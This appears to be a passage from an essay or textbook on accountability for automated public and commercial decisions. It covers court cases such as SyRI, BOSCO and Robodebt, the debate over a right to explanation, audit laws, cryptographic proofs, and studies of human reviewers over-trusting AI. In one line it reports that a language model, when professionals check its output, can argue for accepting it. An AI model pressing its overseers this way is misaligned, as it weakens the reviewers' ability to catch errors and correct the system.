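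The Houston school district used scores from a system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Its developer, SAS, kept the code secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair could go to trial. Teachers had no meaningful way to find out whether a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code had made their scores wrong. Correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, which made the district reluctant to correct any.

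The teachers lost a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use. The constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and a legitimate aim, and the judge found one. The case therefore depended far more on whether teachers could check their scores than on whether the scores measured teaching well. The judge saw no need to make SAS reveal its secrets, since the district could stop using secret scores to dismiss people. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they had no way to verify, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

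The different outcomes make some sense, because Loomis's judge could point to other grounds for the sentence, while a low EVAAS score could be the main reason a teacher lost her job. But this distinction gives officials an incentive to describe every score as one factor among many, and a defendant who cannot see the weights will struggle to prove otherwise.

### SyRI and BOSCO

Dutch judges went further and struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that flagged people who might be committing fraud. It combined records from several public bodies on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The authorities did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and they had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods.

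In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but the law had to strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on privacy. They had too little information to verify that it did, or even to establish how complex the model was. Because the government had to justify the intrusion, the secrecy counted against it, whereas in Wisconsin secrecy had mostly counted against Loomis. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

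A more recent case concerned BOSCO, a Spanish program that is supposed to apply published rules to check whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a transparency organisation, found that the program was refusing some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. Few applicants could read it, but a programmer could compare it with the regulation and find where the two differ, which would help everyone affected by the same error.

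### Robodebt, a simple rule that was unlawful

Disclosure would have done less to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme, because its main fault, averaging people's annual income, could be seen without access to the code. Campaigners and journalists had publicly explained the method within months of the scheme's start in 2016.

The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so an average alone was not evidence of a debt. The scheme still left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful.

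In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, correctly ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal. Carney's decisions were unpublished and applied only to the individual cases, so the department kept sending notices. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, when Deanna Amato's case was before the Federal Court.

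The government then promised to repay about A$721 million. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal". Its recommendations included that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. These precautions are sensible for systems like BOSCO, but Robodebt continued for years after outsiders understood how it worked. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

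The month before, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman had reported a related failure, in which an automated system cancelled the payments of nearly 1,000 jobseekers after the law had changed to require officials to consider each person's circumstances first. Explaining exactly how the system applied its rule would not have made the cancellations lawful, because nobody had made the judgment the law now required.

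## Audits, trials and human reviewers as routes to accountability

The people who won concessions over EVAAS, BOSCO and Robodebt had help from a union, a transparency group or campaigners, but someone who receives a refusal letter usually has to act alone. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people the illusion of a remedy but little help. They want more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. Other critics doubt that individuals have a right to an explanation at all.

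### Critics of an individual right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations of automated decisions would be good to have, but holds that people have a right to them only if the benefits justify the burden on whoever has to provide them. She therefore asks what an explanation would have to contain.

She thinks naming the deciding factor is often not enough. A bank might consider loan history because it shows how people handle credit, or only because it correlates with wealth. An applicant needs to know which to judge whether the rule is fair.

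Taylor sees three obstacles to giving people such explanations. First, it is still unclear whether anyone can reliably identify which factors made the difference to a complex system's decision. Second, asking the system for its reasons makes little sense, and the company behind it often keeps its own reasons secret. Third, even without those problems, organisations would have to reveal far more than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries.

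She recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, even if nobody can find out why. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what men feel.

American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it predicted each patient's future health costs as a substitute for their medical needs. In a 2019 audit, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' records and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same needs, so the algorithm underestimated those needs. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Even an accurate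 explanation of a score, such as "your past costs were low", would probably not have alerted a patient to the problem.

The audit also shows a limit of looking only at outcomes, because Obermeyer's team had to learn that the algorithm was designed to predict costs before they could fix it. Secrecy is also a weak justification for no longer asking for reasons, since a regulator can order a company to disclose them. Taylor herself says people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it became more open. She also admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect fairness and individual autonomy.

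In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg consider three possible rights to an explanation: one of a particular official decision, one based on public reason, and a higher-level one of a whole system. They argue that each right is superfluous, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

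Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, respond to the claim in *The Right to Explanation* that people need explanations to defend their interests. An explanation serves that purpose only if it is true and can be independently checked. In some settings, however, people cannot state the criteria for a good decision in advance because they have to discover them as they go. An employer filling a new kind of job might be in this position, and would choose less well if it had to base every choice on reasons that outsiders could check. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot justify a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust can still require a detailed explanation in particular cases. Their argument is weaker for routine loans, where the lender's criteria are already written into a formula.

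Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo (2025) doubt that most people could use the explanations they got. As Huang and Grote summarise the argument, interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical skill and knowledge of the field. Grote and Paulo prefer a medical model, in which independent bodies certify that a system is safe. Patients don't have to understand how a drug works, because a regulator has examined the trials and can keep the drug off the market.

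### What certification leaves out

The main objection is that such arrangements give the affected person no role. An auditor can approve a lender's model while the refused applicant has to rely on other people to protect her. In his later paper with Huang, Grote himself defends people's ability to contest decisions because it restores some of their agency.

Average results can also hide individual wrongs. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform equally well for every group and still discriminate against one person. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy men and 5% of creditworthy women. An audit that compares the two groups finds no difference, but the lender has still wrongly refused 50 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants.

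Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that most of those 50 need a good appeals process more than an explanation. They may be right, but an appeals body has to know which cases to look at. The 50 are the people most likely to know that something is wrong, but they can't say what unless someone tells them what the lender relied on. Nobody seems to have counted how many unjustified decisions only an explanation would catch, so the claim that they are too rare is untested.

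Freiesleben and colleagues go further, questioning whether an organisation should automate decisions at all if it cannot afford to give people the evidence they need to contest them. They leave open who would provide that evidence, and who would mediate, when the organisation's interests conflict with those of the people affected. An independent auditor with access to the model could do both, so audits and individual challenges can support each other.

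### Pamuk's system-level justification

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that the usual explanations give people much agency. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that uses counterfactuals to tell parents how to keep their child. They might have to stop drinking, get psychiatric treatment or move house. The advice would give them a way to get what they want, but they could not question it or realistically refuse it. The state would gain power over their private lives, and parents who obeyed would make the algorithm's predictions look more accurate.

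Publishing technical details has a different drawback, in her view. Most citizens and many officials can't interpret them, so they have to rely on experts, often from the companies that built the system. Those experts can choose what to emphasise, and they are unelected and hard to remove. This is also a problem for the medical model, because a drug regulator is a public body with legal powers, whereas a company may hire and pay the auditor of its own software.

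Pamuk proposes that officials give the public a *system-level justification*, which must be intelligible, normative and systemic. In other words, ordinary people can understand it, it defends the system by reference to values, and it covers the whole arrangement of data, model, staff and results. She lists five things that someone might be asked to justify:

1. the decision in an individual case
2. the rule or algorithm
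3. the choice of what the system should optimise
4. how developers trained it to do so, and how well they succeeded
5. its effects on relations between people and on who gains and who loses

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure address the first two. She wants officials to focus on the other three, where people made the choices and can defend them even if no one can intuitively understand the model's correlations.

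In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades. It relied on each school's past results and on how teachers ranked their pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. A counterfactual explanation would have shown such a student that a higher class ranking would have led to a better grade. But Pamuk argues that it helped the public to learn that officials had designed the system to limit grade inflation, and which schools were disadvantaged by that choice. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's top civil servant lost their posts. According to Pamuk, the system had broken no law, so the public was applying its own standard of fairness.

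It is hard to tell how much the officials' reasons contributed to the outrage, because the pattern of results might have caused the same outrage without them. But people did hold officials to account for a whole system in this case.

Her American example is less favourable to the proposal. In March 2025 the State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked, and the students saw no evidence against them. Pamuk would have the government say how it defined and labelled support for terrorism, whether the system affected some nationalities more than others, and how many wrongful revocations it would accept to catch one real sympathiser. These are good questions, but she describes the justification as something officials owe to citizens, and the students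 are not citizens. Voters might approve of the system after hearing the answers, but a student who had been mistaken for someone else would still need to see her own file.

Karlan and Kugelberg's objection to explanations of whole systems seems to apply to Pamuk too, but she describes a duty that officials owe to the public, which can exist without any individual right. She concedes that this duty works only where the public is attentive and there is some way to punish officials.

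### Many hands

A forum has to know whom to question. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the *problem of many hands*: when many people contribute to a harmful result, there may be no one whose conduct fully accounts for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers had made mistakes, engineers had removed hardware that would have caught them, and the manufacturer had been slow to believe reports from hospitals, so each group could blame the others. Nissenbaum also warned that people blame the computer itself, and that companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for it.

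A loan refusal can involve a credit bureau, a software company, the bank's data scientists, the manager who set the threshold and the officer who signed the letter. Keeping records at each stage makes it harder for them to blame one another.

| Instrument | What it records | Who has to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design documentation | The target, the training data, the tests and the known weaknesses | The developer | Whether the buyer used the system as intended |
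| Logs | The inputs, output and model version in each case, and any change by staff | The organisation using the system | Whether the rule was a good one |
| Independent audit | Error rates or selection rates, often by group | The developer or user, depending on the fault | Whether one person's result was right |
| Public register | Which systems a public body uses, for what purpose and under whose responsibility | The public body | Whether the entry is accurate |
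| Trial before deployment | Results with the system compared with results without it | Whoever decided to introduce it | Whether performance lasts or carries over to other uses |

Model cards are a common form of documentation. These short documents describe how well a model performs and, as Huang and Grote note, which value judgments went into its design. Documentation and testing also put the burden on the developer to prove that the model is reliable.

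Logs are most useful for reconstructing a single case. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months may be too short for someone who takes a year to discover why she keeps getting rejected.

People can use a register to find out that a system exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. An entry for SyRI could have helped the people it flagged for possible fraud, since the authorities did not automatically notify them. Robodebt's victims already knew about the scheme, so a register would have done little for them.

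Trials provide the best evidence that a system improves results, as the Swedish mammography trial did for breast screening. They are harder to run for parole or lending, because an organisation would have to approve some people at random to learn whether its refusals were right.

### An audit law in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. An independent auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio:

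impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although the figure may help a candidate who sues. The ratio does not show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, or why it rejected a particular candidate.

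Compliance has been poor, or at least hard to see. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have needed one, because the law applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The law gives candidates, journalists and courts audit reports to read, but employers are unlikely to face consequences if the agency rarely looks for violations.

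Even thorough audits may not settle whether a tool is fair. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores the risk to children reported to its child-protection hotline. The county was unusually open about the tool and commissioned outside evaluations, but Pamuk says researchers still reached conflicting conclusions about whether it treats Black and poor families fairly. She blames the lack of a public forum where officials had to defend their goals to the families most affected. Experts can measure disparities but have no special authority to say which ones are acceptable.

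### Proving that a rule was followed without revealing it

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed a cryptographic way to prove that a decision followed a stated procedure while keeping the procedure secret. It would work as follows for the invented lender.

1. Before accepting applications, the lender publishes a *commitment* to its formula and threshold, c = H(rule, r). H is a function that turns any text into a short string of characters, and r is a long random number that stops outsiders from guessing the rule and checking their guesses. The lender can't later find a different rule that gives the same c.
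2. With each decision, the lender supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a calculation which shows that the committed rule, applied to the applicant's data, gives the stated result. It reveals nothing else about the rule.
3. The applicant's software checks the proof. If she goes to court, a judge can order the lender to reveal the rule and r, and confirm that they match c.

The method would expose a lender that claimed to use a threshold of 0.80 for everyone but secretly approved people from a favoured district at 0.65, because the lender could not produce a valid proof for an approval at 0.67. Kroll and colleagues also discuss the lottery for American immigrant visas, where an official could rerun the draw until a friend won. Committing to the random numbers in advance and combining them with numbers from a public source would prevent this.

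A valid proof shows only that the lender applied the rule it had committed to. If that rule contained the lower threshold for the favoured district, every proof would still be valid. The lender could add a proof that the rule ignores a particular input, such as nationality, but other inputs might stand in for it. The method also doesn't check whether the inputs are accurate. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the wrong answer on his COMPAS form, could have received a valid proof that his score was correctly computed from that answer. Generating proofs for a large neural network also takes far more computing power than running the network.

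This technique works very well for a narrow question. It would have helped in the cases where people suspected officials of making exceptions, but it would hardly have helped with Robodebt, which applied its unlawful rule consistently.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

Many laws rely on human reviewers to catch an automated system's errors. Companies that leave them out can be fined, as Uber was for suspending drivers automatically. But a reviewer is a safeguard only if she notices errors and acts on them, and explanations are supposed to help her do so.

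In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They had help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and some also saw explanations of its answers. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

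Doctors did not do much better. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. They were right 73.0% of the time when unaided.

| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 |
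| Deliberately biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased model, they highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have alerted the clinicians. The apparent recovery of about two points was not statistically significant.

More recent studies have tested written advice and professional reviewers. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases and access to a language model's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors given recommendations with planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given only correct ones. The study had no group without AI, so it does not show how the doctors would have scored on their own.

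Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured that race too, in up to 90% of cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 that 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

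Not all of these experiments tested explanations, and studies with planted errors usually contain more errors than real work does. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no detectable difference. This is consistent with the experiments Buijsman cites.

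Reviewers may not look at explanations. In discussing a December 2025 working paper by Alex Chan on people's preference for explanations, the research institute Harvard D3 describes "explanation avoidance" as a problem for organisations that offer explanations nobody uses. The institute also reports that when professionals try to check a language model's output, the model can respond with arguments for accepting it.

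Allegheny County is an encouraging exception. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that, if staff had always followed the tool, the gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and White children would have been 20 percentage points. The actual gap was 9 points. The staff knew what callers had alleged, which the tool did not, and many distrusted its scores. They therefore added evidence, whereas participants in most experiments have only the information the AI has and less time to study it.

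### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Legally requiring a human reviewer can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they ask people to oversee algorithms, which research suggests people can't do well. The promise of oversight then makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker instead of the officials who bought the software.

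Green would move the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. This resembles Pamuk's demand for a justification of the whole system, with the reviewer among the parts that need testing.

An agency would also have to keep testing, because reviewers can lose skills they no longer use. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop.

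One way to use reviewers' time better is to involve them only when somebody appeals, as Glenn Cohen, Boris Babic and colleagues suggested in 2023. A reviewer would then see fewer cases, and each would come with an objection to consider. An appeals system helps only people who know they can appeal and have some idea what to say.

### Staged review in Utah

A pilot in Utah reduces human review in steps. On October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

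Advance approval can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it, while a later review can only correct it. Later correction is tolerable for a skin cream but would be much less so for a prison sentence. The weekly sample can show whether the system is getting worse, but doctors will never look at most patients' cases.

The small number of patients limits what the early stages can show. Suppose one prescription in 200 is harmful. The chance that none of the first 100 is harmful is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so a clean record at that stage would be weak evidence of safety. For 500 patients the chance is 0.995^500, or about 8%. These figures assume the physician recognises every mistake. If she misses half of them, the chance of a clean record over 500 patients rises to about 29%.

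Utah could measure how many mistakes the reviewer misses by occasionally adding invented cases with known errors to the ones she reviews. If she approved many of them, the state would know that the record looked clean partly because she missed errors, and could keep the pilot in its current stage until review improved. The state would also need to check a sample of patients who received no prescription, since reviewing prescriptions cannot identify people the system wrongly turned away.
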